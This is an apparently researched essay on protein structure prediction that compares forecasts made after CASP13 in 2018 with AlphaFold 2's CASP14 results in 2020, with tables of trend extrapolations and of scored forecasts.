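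The other groups' results matter as much as the winner's for judging what people could have expected. Kryshtafovych and colleagues plotted the score of the best model for each target against the target's difficulty, as they had for earlier rounds. The trend line had always dropped steeply towards the hardest targets, but at CASP13 it stayed level, above 60 throughout. They found almost no difference in target difficulty from the previous two rounds. When they averaged the six best groups on each target, the line was still much improved, though by somewhat less.

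The same pattern is clearer in contact prediction. The best precision was 70%, and several groups came close to it. The two highest-ranked contact methods were Xu's and TripletRes. DeepMind converted its distances into contacts only for a later comparison, in which it came out ahead. Shrestha, Fajardo and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13*, calculated that the best group of CASP12 would have finished below the top third at CASP13. They also saw a lot of room for improvement. Precision over the L/5 most confident pairs ignores the contacts that a method misses. On a measure that also counts missed contacts, and looks at the top L pairs, the leading methods scored about 24%.

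Several university groups shared in these advances. The University of Missouri's MULTICOM system ranked third of the 98 entrants in both template-free and template-based modelling. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019) credits the system's deep networks for predicting contacts and choosing between models. *Prediction of interresidue contacts with DeepMetaPSICOV in CASP13* (Kandathil, Greener and Jones, 2019) describes the deep network for contact prediction that the University College London group entered and made freely available. Jones also advised DeepMind on AlphaFold 1. For one free modelling domain of 139 residues with almost no known relatives, the assessors' best cluster contained 106 similar models, and its representative model was 2.3 ångströms from the true structure.

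New methods also needed fewer sequences. Kryshtafovych and colleagues measured alignment depth as the effective number of sequences, which discounts near-duplicates, divided by the length of the protein. Every free modelling target with a ratio above 1 had at least one model that scored over 50, as did most targets with a ratio above 0.1. For a protein of 200 residues, a ratio of 0.1 means 20 effectively different sequences. Predictors at CASP12 had needed several hundred.

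### "Essentially solved"

The organisers wrote in their overview of the round that the new methods "essentially solve" the problem of predicting the fold topology of single proteins, provided that enough sequences from the protein's family are known. They put the requirement at a few dozen and added that most families already had that many. The claim, made a year before CASP14, was a sharp change from twelve years earlier, when the organisers had reported a standstill in free modelling.

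The claim also covered only the overall course of the chain. In the same paragraph the organisers warned that the field was still "a long way" from the accuracy of X-ray structures and from models good enough for designing drugs. They expected deep learning to help next with refinement, error estimates and complexes of several proteins. The phrase "essentially solved", taken at face value, would have made a reader too optimistic about 2018, but the whole paragraph suggested that accurate structures, which AlphaFold 2 would soon deliver, were a separate and distant problem.

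Even for topology, the evidence was weaker than the phrase suggests. The organisers based their trend line on the best model that any group submitted for each target. A biologist studying a single protein could not pick the best model this way, because nobody can tell in advance which of a hundred groups will be right. AlQuraishi instead plotted the average scores of the best and second-best groups in each round, and on that basis he called the problem unsolved. He estimated that the field could predict the overall fold very well for perhaps 30% of proteins and reasonably well for another 20%. The two verdicts are more compatible than they seem, because the organisers were judging what the field could achieve collectively, while AlQuraishi was judging what a user could rely on.

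The free modelling assessors took a position somewhere in between. Abriata and Dal Peraro called CASP12 and CASP13 two consecutive "huge transformations" and listed twelve hard domains on which many groups had come close to atomic resolution for the backbone, but they could not name a best model for two very difficult domains. Their paper, *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13* (2019), reports a "sizable improvement" that built on the progress from CASP11 to CASP12, and reports that for every hard domain at least one model roughly captured the overall shape, probably for the first time. In their conclusions at the meeting, they credited machine learning combined with co-evolution and singled out no group. They wondered whether some predictors had access to special sequence databases, but according to its slides, DeepMind used only standard ones.

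### Two rounds in one

AlQuraishi published the most quantitative estimate of the size of the jump at the time. He took the average gain in mean GDT_TS per round between CASP10 and CASP12 as the expected gain for CASP13. The second-placed entrant, from the Zhang group, improved by almost exactly that amount. AlphaFold 1 improved by about 1.8 times as much, which he summed up as "two CASPs in one". He told readers to treat the figure with great caution, since it rested on only a few recent rounds and the difficulty of the targets varies.

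AlQuraishi's baseline averages two gains, from CASP10 to CASP11 and from CASP11 to CASP12. He describes the first as tiny, because few of the CASP11 targets had enough related sequences for the new co-evolution methods, and the second as large. The average is therefore about half of the second gain, and AlphaFold 1's gain of nearly twice the average is roughly equal to the second. Elsewhere in the post, he says that the advance from CASP11 to CASP12 was about as big as DeepMind's in absolute terms and had made few if any headlines. So AlphaFold 1 was an anomaly compared with its contemporaries, but the best score had risen about as fast between the two previous rounds. Measured from before CASP11, progress also looked like an acceleration after ten flat years. There were too few data points to tell whether progress was steady or accelerating.

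AlQuraishi also found a good trend on the stricter score, GDT_HA, but results there were much further from anything he would call a solution. Designing a small drug molecule requires an accuracy of about 1 ångström in the pocket where it binds, and he could not tell whether the field had made any progress toward that accuracy.

The team behind Foldit, an online game in which players fold and design proteins, gave a similar assessment in a January 2020 blog post explaining AlphaFold 1 to its players. It called the result an incredible achievement and a significant step, but said that structure prediction was still "far from 'solved'" because AlphaFold 1 often struggled with proteins that have few relatives. The team also pointed out that other groups had been predicting distances in 2018, and that a network nobody can interpret had not improved anyone's understanding of how sequence determines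 structure. Foldit had close ties to David Baker's laboratory, one of DeepMind's competitors, and a scientist from that laboratory contributed to the post.

The data science site KDnuggets remarked on how ordinary the method was. Its article *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) noted that deep learning was only one part of the process, although readers might expect DeepMind to have used a massive network that went straight from sequence to structure. AlQuraishi thought that DeepMind's publicity explained much of the general attention, and that an academic group with the same scores would not have had the same headlines.

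### Why it looked like normal progress

AlQuraishi's post is also the best record of the mood at the meeting. He writes that most of the academics he spoke to were at first afraid that DeepMind had outwitted them with a brilliant new insight, then relieved to find that its ideas were close to what the field was already thinking. Finally, they played the result down a little, as an incremental advance that Alphabet's money had paid for. This is one participant's impression, and his own method had done poorly in the round. But he wrote it down within weeks and included himself among those who reacted this way, which makes it more credible than most such recollections.

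The relief was well founded, because nearly every component of AlphaFold 1 had a precedent. Researchers had estimated distances from sequence alignments as early as 1994, and in 2012 Xu and a co-author proposed an energy function specific to each protein. Xu's group had applied deep image-style networks to couplings before CASP12. The correction for common distances dated back to the statistical potentials of the early 2000s and before. DeepMind's contribution was to feed the whole predicted distribution into such a potential and to do each part better than others had.

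AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's lead came from ideas and half from engineering. He counted the use of the full distribution and the reference correction as ideas, and the network itself as engineering. Experiments that Senior and colleagues published a year later suggest that engineering had a larger share. The reference correction, whose effect had surprised AlQuraishi, made only a slight difference. Accuracy began to fall only when they merged the 64 distance ranges into fewer than six, so the fine detail of the distributions mattered little. How well the network predicted the distances mattered most.

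Computing power explains less of AlphaFold 1's success than many academics assumed, at least for the finished system. One training run took about five days on eight graphics processors, which a well-equipped university group could have afforded. Nobody outside DeepMind could see how much computing the team had used on designs it tried and dropped. AlQuraishi argued that the final ideas looked simple only because about ten people, with software engineers and plenty of hardware, had been able to test alternatives quickly. Academic groups guarded their discoveries until CASP results came out, so they learned from one another's work only about once every two years. AlQuraishi thought the Xu and Zhang groups together had known enough to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold 1, and that without DeepMind such a system might have appeared at CASP14, though he called this highly speculative.

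If he was right, DeepMind had reached one round early what the academics would have reached anyway, and they should be able to catch up fast. Some evidence that they could came in January 2020, the month DeepMind's paper appeared in print. Baker's laboratory published trRosetta, which predicted the relative orientation of residues as well as their distances and gave better models than AlphaFold 1 on a set of past CASP targets. The comparison was not blind, since the structures were already known, but it supported the view that AlphaFold 1 was a strong entry that other groups could still beat. AlQuraishi warned his colleagues against reading too much into the jump, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event and the benefit of its engineering might not recur.

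AlQuraishi noticed that AlphaFold 1's way of finding the fold did not fit this picture. For two decades the standard recipe had been to predict some features of the protein and hand them to an elaborate program that searched for the fold. AlphaFold 1 replaced that search with a few hundred steps of gradient descent, and DeepMind concluded in its slides that the search was becoming less important than the network's predictions. AlQuraishi's own method, a single trained network that went from sequence to structure, had met resistance largely because it did no searching. He wrote that the old recipe was so entrenched that most people could not see it as unnecessary, and that this had been true of DeepMind's team, which used it for the first half of the round.

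## What was forecast between CASP13 and CASP14

In the same December 2018 post that explained the CASP13 result, two years before CASP14, AlQuraishi estimated how long the remaining problems would take. Several of his estimates included scores, time periods and conditions, while most of his colleagues wrote about the coming years only in general terms.

### AlQuraishi's estimates

*AlphaFold @ CASP13* contains no single date for solving protein folding, because AlQuraishi judged each part of the problem separately.

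| Problem | Estimate in December 2018 | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mean GDT_TS on hard targets | about 85 in two rounds, by 2022 | the trend, including AlphaFold 1, continues |
| Overall fold, from a family's alignment | a solution conceivable within about five years | the trend continues |
| Combining the Xu and Zhang groups' methods | a gain of about half a normal round | the methods partly complement each other |
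| Structure from a single sequence | could be 20 years away | no sign of real progress at CASP13 |
| Binding pockets accurate to about 1 ångström | no date | unclear whether there was any detectable progress |
| The folding process itself | no date, but "very far from being solved" | none given |

The 85 is a mean, so some predictions could still fail. Nine targets scoring 90 and one scoring 40, for example, would average 85. AlQuraishi thought that at this level people could call the problem solved for the overall fold, but he was not forecasting models as accurate as a good crystal structure.

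His forecast depended on the trend continuing, but he wrote that there was "no real reason to believe" it would, at least without new conceptual breakthroughs. Researchers in other branches of machine learning could count on growing datasets to improve their results, but experimentalists were not producing new protein structures at an increasing rate. Later in the post, he wrote that there were compelling arguments on both sides, and that a solution for the overall fold might come mainly from better engineering. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier doubt that the trend would continue without new ideas. He gave no probability for either outcome. At most, readers can conclude that he thought a solution for overall folds was possible by about 2023 and would not have been surprised if it took longer.

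The 20-year estimate was for predicting a structure from a single protein's sequence. Methods based on co-evolution use a whole family of related proteins and predict something close to the family's average fold. They reveal much less about the effect of a single mutation, or about a designed protein that has no relatives. AlQuraishi was working on single-sequence prediction himself and thought CASP13 had brought it no closer. Kryshtafovych and colleagues mention a little evidence against him from that round, a designed protein without related sequences that several groups modelled very accurately. Designed proteins are often more regular than natural ones, though, so this one success did not show that natural proteins without relatives had become easy to predict.

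AlQuraishi warned that a rising average score could mislead about accuracy in binding pockets. Suppose a model of a 200-residue protein is perfect except for ten residues around the active site, each 3 ångströms out of place. Those ten residues each lose half their credit, so the GDT_TS falls by only 2.5 points, to 97.5, although a drug designer could not use the pocket. A forecast of an average score of 85 was therefore not a forecast of when models would become useful for designing drugs.

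In April 2019, AlQuraishi discussed CASP13 in *Protein Deep Learning*, an episode of the Software Engineering Daily podcast. He said that DeepMind "certainly didn't solve the problem" but had made substantial progress, and that experiments remained the gold standard for the time being. He also mentioned a period of five to ten years, but for systems biology, the modelling of many molecules or cells at once. He came closer to a forecast for CASP14 when he said that structure prediction suited DeepMind because others had already defined the question, and that he expected the company to provide "very tough competition" on such problems.

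In the peer-reviewed version of his post, a letter published in May 2019, AlQuraishi moved the date back a little. He now called a mean GDT_TS of about 85 "conceivable" in about five years, or around 2024, instead of possible in two rounds. In the post he had stressed that the number of known structures was not growing faster. In the letter he stressed that the number of known sequences was growing exponentially, which made some improvement almost certain even without new methods. Both can be true, because structures supply the examples on which a network trains and sequences supply the alignment for each new protein. But the new argument made his forecast for overall folds less dependent on a breakthrough. He now described new concepts as necessary only for predicting a structure from a single sequence, and he dropped the 20-year figure.

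### What the CASP papers and reviews expected

In their October 2019 overview, the CASP13 organisers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, wrote that deep learning was likely to bring further gains at CASP14 and that it would be interesting to see how large they were, but gave no estimate. The open questions they listed about the networks were mostly about how to design the existing type, such as which variant of image-style network and which training settings worked best. They evidently expected predictors to improve the tools of 2018, and did not discuss replacing them.

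They did name the obstacle they expected next. Many proteins take their final shape only in contact with other proteins, but the methods of the time modelled each chain alone. In recent rounds, the refinement assessors had found that 10 to 15% of targets could not be significantly improved by any group, and at CASP13 they traced some of these failures to missing partners. One CASP13 target was a complex in which three copies of a chain wind their strands around one another, and predictors got the winding wrong. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the field critically needed methods that include a protein's surroundings. If they were right, models of single chains would soon stop improving without that information, even if the networks got better.

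*A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13*, from August 2019, suggests that future rounds should score side chains wherever the backbone is accurate enough, stop splitting large proteins into separately scored parts, and check the error estimates for each residue. It also suggests measuring a target's difficulty by how hard its contacts and distances are to predict. Assessors have no reason to score the side chains of models with the wrong fold, so Abriata and Dal Peraro, who assessed the hard targets, must have expected accurate backbones to become common on those targets. They gave no timetable for the changes.

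Researchers who worked on accuracy expected improvements to come from simulating physics. Adiyaman and McGuffin's May 2019 review, *Methods for the Refinement of Protein Structure 3D Models*, described structure prediction as building models, judging them, and refining the best. It called refinement the "last milestone" before predictions matched experiment. Adiyaman and McGuffin thought the most promising method was molecular dynamics, which simulates the movement of every atom in small time steps. They thought it could reach near-experimental accuracy if computers and scoring methods improved.

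Their own account suggests that this was far off. At CASP10 one leading group's protocol needed 75,000 processor-core hours to refine a single model, or about 12 days on 256 cores. Unrestricted simulations tended to drift away from the true structure because the formulas for the forces between atoms were imperfect. Groups therefore held parts of the model in place, but holding them too firmly kept the model from improving. Adiyaman and McGuffin illustrate their own CASP13 method with a target on which it raised the GDT_HA from 41.9 to 44.6. Even with many repetitions, gains of this size would have taken years to close the gap to experiment. Both reviewers developed refinement methods and had reason to think refinement would remain necessary. They mention AlphaFold 1 once, as a source of distances that might guide future refinement.

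In their August 2019 review, *Advances in protein structure prediction and design*, Kuhlman and Bradley described a similar division of labour. Fast, simplified models find the approximate fold, then a slower program with a detailed energy function supplies the atomic detail that drug design needs. They saw the need for deep alignments as the main limit on co-evolution methods. By one definition they cited, a deep alignment has at least 64√L non-redundant sequences for a protein of L residues, or about 900 for a protein of 200. That figure came from work before CASP13, where far fewer sequences had usually been enough to predict the overall shape. They named machine learning as a promising way around the shortage, especially for protein families found only in eukaryotes, because new sequence data came mostly from bacteria and did little for those families.

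Experts also disagreed about how much the growing number of known protein sequences would help. AlQuraishi treated it in his letter as a near guarantee of progress. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that sequences collected from soil, seawater and similar sources had deepened the alignments of two hard CASP13 targets from barely adequate to good, but had generally made only a modest difference so far.

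AlQuraishi's is the only forecast with both a score and a date in the parts of the CASP papers, reviews, blog posts and interview discussed here. This search was narrow, and forecasting platforms and newspaper archives may hold others, including some from experimentalists, whose expectations are barely recorded in the sources discussed here.

### How the forecast depends on the trend line

AlQuraishi plotted the best group's mean GDT_TS at each CASP but did not give the values. A non-specialist blogging as automatic-ally (2018), in *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, read them off the plots a few weeks after the conference. The mean had risen from 40 at CASP12 to about 58 at CASP13, and the GDT_HA from 27 to 40. The blogger concluded that the field was only about two more gains of that size away from a score of 100, but repeated AlQuraishi's warning that those gains might require new insights.

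Observers could have drawn different predictions from these readings, depending on the trend they assumed. AlphaFold 1 gained 18 points, which AlQuraishi put at 1.8 times the average gain per round from CASP10 to CASP12. That average was therefore about 10 points, and the best group's mean at CASP10 was about 20. The table extends five possible trends from the CASP13 figure of 58. Its figures are calculated from the plot readings, and nobody quoted here published them as forecasts.

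| Period extrapolated | Gain per round | CASP14 (2020) | CASP15 (2022) | First round at 90 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat decade before CASP10 | 0 | 58 | 58 | never |
| CASP5 to CASP13 | 38 / 8, about 5 | 63 | 68 | CASP20 (2032) |
| CASP10 to CASP12 | 10 | 68 | 78 | CASP17 (2026) |
| CASP10 to CASP13 | 38 / 3, about 13 | 71 | 83 | CASP16 (2024) |
| CASP12 to CASP13 | 18 | 76 | 94 | CASP15 (2022) |

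Rounding the last two scores to 40 and 60 changes the 76 to 80. The numbers are rough. The CASP10 mean of 20 is what a random model scores, so the true average gain was probably a little smaller than 10.

AlQuraishi's forecast of 85 for 2022 is close to the 83 given by extrapolating the average gain from CASP10 to CASP13. That is probably what he meant by a trend adjusted for AlphaFold, in which case he averaged AlphaFold 1's gain with the smaller ones before it. Extrapolating from the latest gain alone would have given 94 for the same year. A reader who averaged all the gains since 2002 would have expected to wait until the 2030s, which is closer to the "decades" that the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan attributed to many in the field in DeepMind's announcement after the result.

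Progress had been flat for a decade because no method could extract reliable contacts from alignments, a problem that had since been solved. Anyone who still forecast flat progress in 2019 would have had to believe that deep learning had already produced all the improvement it could. The steepest line, from CASP12 to CASP13, had more support than a single step usually has, since the gain from CASP11 to CASP12 had been about as large. But the two gains had different causes, co-evolution at CASP12 and deep networks at CASP13, so extending the line meant assuming that a third advance of the same size would arrive by CASP14. The only candidate AlQuraishi named, combining the methods of the Xu and Zhang groups, was worth half a normal round's progress, or about 5 points on this scale, and AlphaFold 1 had probably already captured much of that gain.

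A straight-line forecast also does not account for the maximum score of 100. An observer who expected each round to remove a fixed share of the remaining error would have been more cautious. AlphaFold 1 cut the distance to 100 by 30%, from 60 points to 42. Another 30% cut would give a score of about 71 at CASP14, and the same cut each round would give about 90 at CASP17 in 2026.

None of these methods gives a score of 90 in 2020. That would have taken a gain of 32 points in one round, more than three times the average gain and about 1.8 times AlphaFold 1's. Someone could have reached 90 by assuming that each gain would be 1.8 times the last (10, then 18, then 32), but the last two individual gains were about equal, so there was no reason, based on the scores, to expect a larger one.

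Experimental accuracy was further away on the stricter score, GDT_HA. It is usually 10 to 20 points lower than GDT_TS, so a model with a GDT_TS of 90 would have a GDT_HA of about 70 to 80. If the best group had started from 40 at CASP13 and repeated AlphaFold 1's gain of 13 points each time, it would have reached 66 at CASP15, 79 at CASP16 and 92 at CASP17. Even with this most favourable step, the best group would again have reached experimental accuracy in 2024 or 2026.

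The best precision in contact prediction had risen by 20 percentage points or more in each of the last two rounds, and another 20 would have taken it from 70% to about 90% at CASP14. For 10 of the 31 free modelling targets at CASP13, the best predictions were already 100% correct. However, Shrestha and colleagues had put the leading methods at only about 24% on a score that also penalises missed contacts. In 2019, the two published measures therefore showed very different amounts of room for improvement.

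### What outsiders could see before November 2020

CASP compares prediction methods blind every two years, and little could replace it between rounds. Predictors could enter public servers in CAMEO, a continuous blind test, but AlQuraishi considered its targets often too easy to separate good methods from very good ones. He also reported that DeepMind had no plans to release its source code and was unlikely to open a prediction server in the near term. Nobody outside the company could therefore measure its progress. The CASP organisers had started a side project in which biologists nominated 35 small proteins for predictors to model, but by October 2019 experimentalists had solved only one of the structures.

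The most detailed public information about DeepMind's work described AlphaFold 1, the system it had already used at CASP13. Senior and colleagues published a first account in November 2019. *Nature* received DeepMind's main paper on the system, Senior (2020), on 2 April 2019 and published it online on 15 January 2020, when the system was about a year and a half old.

AlphaFold 1 owed most of its accuracy to its distance predictions, so a careful reader of the two papers would have inferred that DeepMind would try to improve those predictions with a larger network or more sequences. That suggests a further gain of the same kind. DeepMind did not build on that design for its 2020 entry, so no one could have predicted that entry from the papers. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, DeepMind's later paper on AlphaFold 2, describes the new system as "entirely redesigned".

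Little more than a year after the CASP13 conference, Baker's laboratory outperformed AlphaFold 1 on past targets with trRosetta. This was good evidence against a return to the flat decade, but poor evidence of how large the next step would be, because the test was not blind. It also made a modest forecast look more sensible, since trRosetta kept the general method of AlphaFold 1, in which a network predicts the geometry between pairs of residues and a separate program finds a shape to match. The best academic laboratory had improved that method by adding one more kind of prediction, so it was reasonable to expect DeepMind to do something similar.

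Researchers had also published networks that went from sequence to structure in one trained system. AlQuraishi had entered his own, the recurrent geometric network (RGN), in CASP13. The organisers' software rejected its first predictions because some angles in the chain were physically impossible, and he had to pass them through Rosetta before CASP would accept them. On one hard target the result resembled the true structure overall but scored only 34 because the local details were wrong. NEMO, another group's system that simulated folding inside the network, did not enter. Both systems used far less information than the leading methods, and neither used a full alignment. In his letter AlQuraishi called such methods "not yet broadly competitive" and expected them to provide a complementary path as they matured. Given their scores, outsiders had little reason to think that a system of this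 type would lead in 2020.

In March 2020 DeepMind released predictions for several proteins of the new coronavirus whose structures nobody had yet determined by experiment. The release showed that the company was still working on structure prediction and thought its models good enough to be useful in an emergency. DeepMind warned that no experiment had verified the predictions, and without experimental structures nobody could calculate a GDT_TS. Until laboratories solved some of the same proteins, outsiders could judge the predictions' accuracy only from the company's own error estimates.

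The most informative evidence stayed inside DeepMind. A New Statesman article reports that John Jumper, who led work on AlphaFold there, began to see gains that were "quite scarily good" in the autumn of the previous year. The article dates from the pandemic, and predictors submitted their CASP14 models in the summer of 2020, so he most likely meant the autumn of 2019. If so, DeepMind's researchers had reason to expect a large jump about a year before the result, when the newest public account of their work described a system from 2018.

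## The CASP14 result compared with the forecasts

AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS across the CASP14 targets was 92.4. On free modelling targets, the hardest kind, its median was 87.0, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*. AlphaFold 1 had averaged about 60 on hard targets two years earlier, and extrapolating even the steepest trend in the earlier scores would have given no more than about 80 for 2020.

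### How accurate the models were

At CASP13, the organisers' trend line for the best models ended a little above 60 for the hardest targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that at CASP14 it started at about 95 for the easiest targets and fell only to about 85 for the hardest. About two thirds of the 96 targets had a model scoring above 90. Kinch (2021) counts 23 free modelling targets among the 96. About 30% of those had a model scoring above 90, and 75% had one scoring at least 80.

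AlphaFold 2 produced nearly all of these models, though the published counts differ slightly. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* credits it with the best model for 88 of 97 targets. The assessors Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues (2021) counted 89 of 97 in *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14*, while the organisers found only four targets on which another group scored higher. The counts of 89 and four are consistent if AlphaFold 2 submitted models for only 93 of the 97 targets, the number that both AlQuraishi and Lupas and colleagues give. At CASP13, AlphaFold 1 had produced the best model for only about a third of the targets.

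AlphaFold 2's lead was largest on free modelling targets, which had always been the hardest to predict. The review *Protein Structure Prediction* compares the average TM-scores of several leading methods. On targets with an easy template, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.95 and the next best, the Zhang group's server, 0.85. On free modelling targets, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.84 and the next best, David Baker's group, 0.61. At CASP13, AlphaFold 1's summed z-score on hard targets had been 1.4 times that of the second group. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* reports that AlphaFold 2's summed z-score at CASP14 was two to three times those of its rivals, depending on the class of target.

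Published figures for the typical backbone error of AlphaFold 2's models differ. AlQuraishi reports that half of the models had an RMSD below 1.6 ångströms over the alpha carbons. DeepMind's own paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, gives a median of 0.96 ångströms, but it leaves out the worst 5% of residues in each model. The two medians are compatible because a few badly placed residues can greatly increase an RMSD. For example, if 95 residues of a 100-residue protein are 1 ångström out and five in a loose tail are 6 ångströms out, the RMSD over all the residues is the square root of (95 × 1 + 5 × 36) / 100, or about 1.7 ångströms. Without the tail, it is 1 ångström.

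The third figure is harder to reconcile with the others. In the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* (2020), a doctoral student who had attended the conference calculated a mean RMSD of 3.8 ångströms, with only 36% of the models under 2 ångströms. A few very poor models raise a mean more than a median. The student may also have measured whole chains instead of separate domains, in which case two accurate domains at a slightly wrong angle would produce a large error.

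Only five of the 93 models scored below 70. AlQuraishi notes that two of the five targets were NMR structures and three belonged to complexes of several chains. The organisers examined the three worst. One of the NMR proteins moves between shapes, and the best model may match one of them. The models of the other agreed better with the raw NMR measurements than the published structure did. The third was a piece of a bacterial flagellum in which 52 chains interlock, each occupying part of its neighbour's fold. CASP had not told entrants how the chains fit together.

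These explanations are plausible, but people have a reason to look for faults in the experiment only when the score is poor. Across all the targets, agreement was lower where the experimental data were poorer. This is better evidence, but it is also hard to interpret because the hardest targets tended to have the poorest data.

### Group 427 and target T1100

The assessors saw these results months before the public did. At an online meeting in August 2020, they discussed the predictions of an entrant they knew only as group 427. Lupas and colleagues recall that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow".

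Cheating was conceivable, because researchers have already solved the structures of many CASP targets and could leak them. Lupas's laboratory in Tübingen could offer a protein whose structure nobody could leak, because nobody had it. The protein was a microbial membrane receptor, and the laboratory had failed for almost a decade to solve its structure from X-ray data. An X-ray detector records the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase, the position of the wave in its cycle, and a crystallographer needs both to locate the atoms. One remedy, molecular replacement, takes approximate phases from a model of a similar shape, but it works only if the model is close to the true structure.

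The receptor became target T1100, and Lupas and colleagues report that they easily solved its structure with group 427's models. Those models scored about 80 on GDT_TS. The next best groups scored about 55, and their models had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be useful.

A later test qualifies the word "readily". Pereira and colleagues ran AlphaFold 2's models through an automatic molecular replacement program that cuts away the parts a predictor marks as least reliable. For T1100, the program succeeded only when it kept 20 to 25% of the model. AlphaFold 2 had predicted part of the receptor very accurately, but the overall shape was not quite accurate enough for the program to use more of the model. The prediction was still far more than the laboratory had managed with other methods.

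AlphaFold 2's models also helped solve structures other than T1100. Pereira and colleagues tested the models on 32 sets of crystal data. They solved 26 with the complete models, four more with trimmed models, and another with a single domain. The one failure involved six copies of a protein in data of modest resolution, a difficult case for molecular replacement with any model. The Oxford student reports from the conference that Henning Tidow's group had worked for about two years on a membrane protein called FoxB, and solved it within hours of receiving AlphaFold 2's models.

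The assessors also considered whether the result could be explained by CASP14 being an easy round, which AlQuraishi says had worried him too. But the targets were less similar to known structures than those of the previous few rounds, and by that measure harder.

### Scoring the forecasts

AlQuraishi has described his 2018 forecast in several ways, and the size of his error depends on which version is used. His original post gave a mean GDT_TS on hard targets. After the CASP14 result, he restated his expectation as a median GDT_TS between 70 and 90 at CASP15, and as a median backbone error of 4 ångströms by 2022. The table lists the restated versions separately because he published them after he knew the result.

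| Forecast | Date written | Result in 2020 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlQuraishi: mean GDT_TS of about 85 on hard targets by 2022, if the trend continued | December 2018 | median of 87.0 on free modelling targets | score about right, date two years too late |
| AlQuraishi: the same score conceivable by about 2024 | May 2019 | as above | date four years too late |
| AlQuraishi: solution for overall folds conceivable by about 2023 | December 2018 | all but five of 93 models at 70 or above | inside the period he gave |
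| CASP13 organisers: further gains from deep learning, size unknown | October 2019 | trend line for the hardest targets up by about 25 points | right direction, no size to score |
| CASP13 organisers: critical need for methods that include a protein's surroundings | October 2019 | about two thirds of targets above 90 without them | wrong for most targets, right for a few in complexes |
| Adiyaman and McGuffin: molecular dynamics the most promising route to near-experimental accuracy | May 2019 | no refined model approached AlphaFold 2's direct predictions | wrong route |
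| AlQuraishi, restated: median backbone error of 4 ångströms by 2022 | December 2020 | 1.6 ångströms | 2.5 times too large, two years too late |
| AlQuraishi, restated: median GDT_TS of 70 to 90 by 2022 | December 2020 | 92.4 | 2 to 22 points too low, two years too late |

AlQuraishi's published forecast was closer to the result than his later descriptions of it suggest. In one round, AlphaFold 2 reached about the score he had expected after two. The comparison makes his forecast look slightly better than it was, because a few failures lower a mean more than a median. If three of the 23 free modelling targets scored 40 points below the rest, the mean would fall by about five points. His forecast also covered the borderline class next to free modelling, where AlphaFold 2 did better.

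A fairer comparison is with the score his forecast implied for 2020, which is about 71, halfway between AlphaFold 1's 58 and the 85 he predicted. AlphaFold 2 scored some 16 points higher, more than the gain in a normal round.

The trend underestimated the result by more on GDT_HA, the stricter score. Another gain the size of AlphaFold 1's would have raised the best group's mean from 40 to 53. Pereira and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's median was around 80 at every level of difficulty, which the trend would not have reached until 2024. The accuracy of the structural details was thus a bigger surprise than that of the overall shape. In 2018, AlQuraishi had declined to predict when methods would get those details right.

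Contact prediction fell short of its forecast. The trend pointed to a best precision of about 90% at CASP14, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues report no improvement on the 70% reached in 2018. They suggest that predictors had put their effort into distances instead. Anyone using contact precision to forecast the accuracy of the structures would have underestimated it.

### Right about the field, wrong about one entrant

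AlQuraishi wrote that his expectation of 4 ångströms by 2022 looked "about right" for the next best group, and the figures support this. DeepMind's paper gives that group a median error of 2.8 ångströms, again excluding the worst 5% of residues. AlphaFold 2's error over all residues was about 1.7 times its error with that exclusion. If the same ratio holds for the runner-up, its full error was about 4.7 ångströms in 2020, and it would have needed only a modest gain to reach 4 by 2022.

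The runner-up, the Baker group, fits the GDT_TS version of AlQuraishi's forecast less well. Its median GDT_HA on free modelling targets was above 40. GDT_TS usually runs 10 to 20 points higher, which puts the group in the fifties or low sixties, well short of the 71 that his published forecast implied. The harder targets of 2020 may account for part of the shortfall, but the two versions of the forecast were never equivalent. *Blind Assessment of Monomeric AlphaFold2 Protein Structure Models with Experimental NMR Data* equates an average backbone error of about 4 ångströms with a GDT_TS of 50, while on the organisers' figures a score of 80 corresponds to about 2.5 ångströms. The version that fits the runner-up is more modest, and AlQuraishi produced it after the event. He was not claiming credit with it, but it makes the rest of the field look closer to his forecast than it was.

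Other groups also improved. Even without AlphaFold 2, the trend line for the best models was well above CASP13's, and automatic servers did about as well as the best groups of any kind had two years before. Pereira and colleagues found that the second-best method of 2020 outperformed AlphaFold 1's results from 2018. But the other groups' best models predicted side chains no more accurately than the best models of CASP12.

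If AlQuraishi's forecast was roughly fair for everyone except DeepMind, he understood the shared methods well and how fast they were improving. That would not make the forecast good, because he was predicting the best score, which a single entrant can set. In most rounds the leading groups finished close together, so the best score moved with the rest. At CASP13, AlphaFold 1's larger gain had begun to separate the best score from the others. AlQuraishi averaged DeepMind's jump into the general trend, which was reasonable if the company's arrival was a one-time event, as he suspected. A separate forecast for DeepMind would have rested on a single data point, but it would have made the uncertainty clear.

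The distinction also mattered to anyone who wanted to use the forecast. A biologist planning to spend five years on a crystal structure needed to know when some method would make the work unnecessary, and could not learn that from the average progress of a hundred groups.

There are two reasons to be careful with this defence. First, the other groups' results don't show how the field would have done without DeepMind, because the Baker and Zhang groups both built many of AlphaFold 1's ideas into their 2020 pipelines, according to the Oxford student. Without DeepMind, the field might have fallen further behind the forecast. Second, almost any forecast can be made to look right if its defender can choose, after the result, which entrants it applied to. AlQuraishi gave no probabilities in 2018, so nobody can tell whether he had allowed for a small chance of such a jump or none at all.

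He judged his own forecast more harshly. When readers on Twitter credited him with predicting the result, he replied that he "most certainly had not".

### What people remembered expecting

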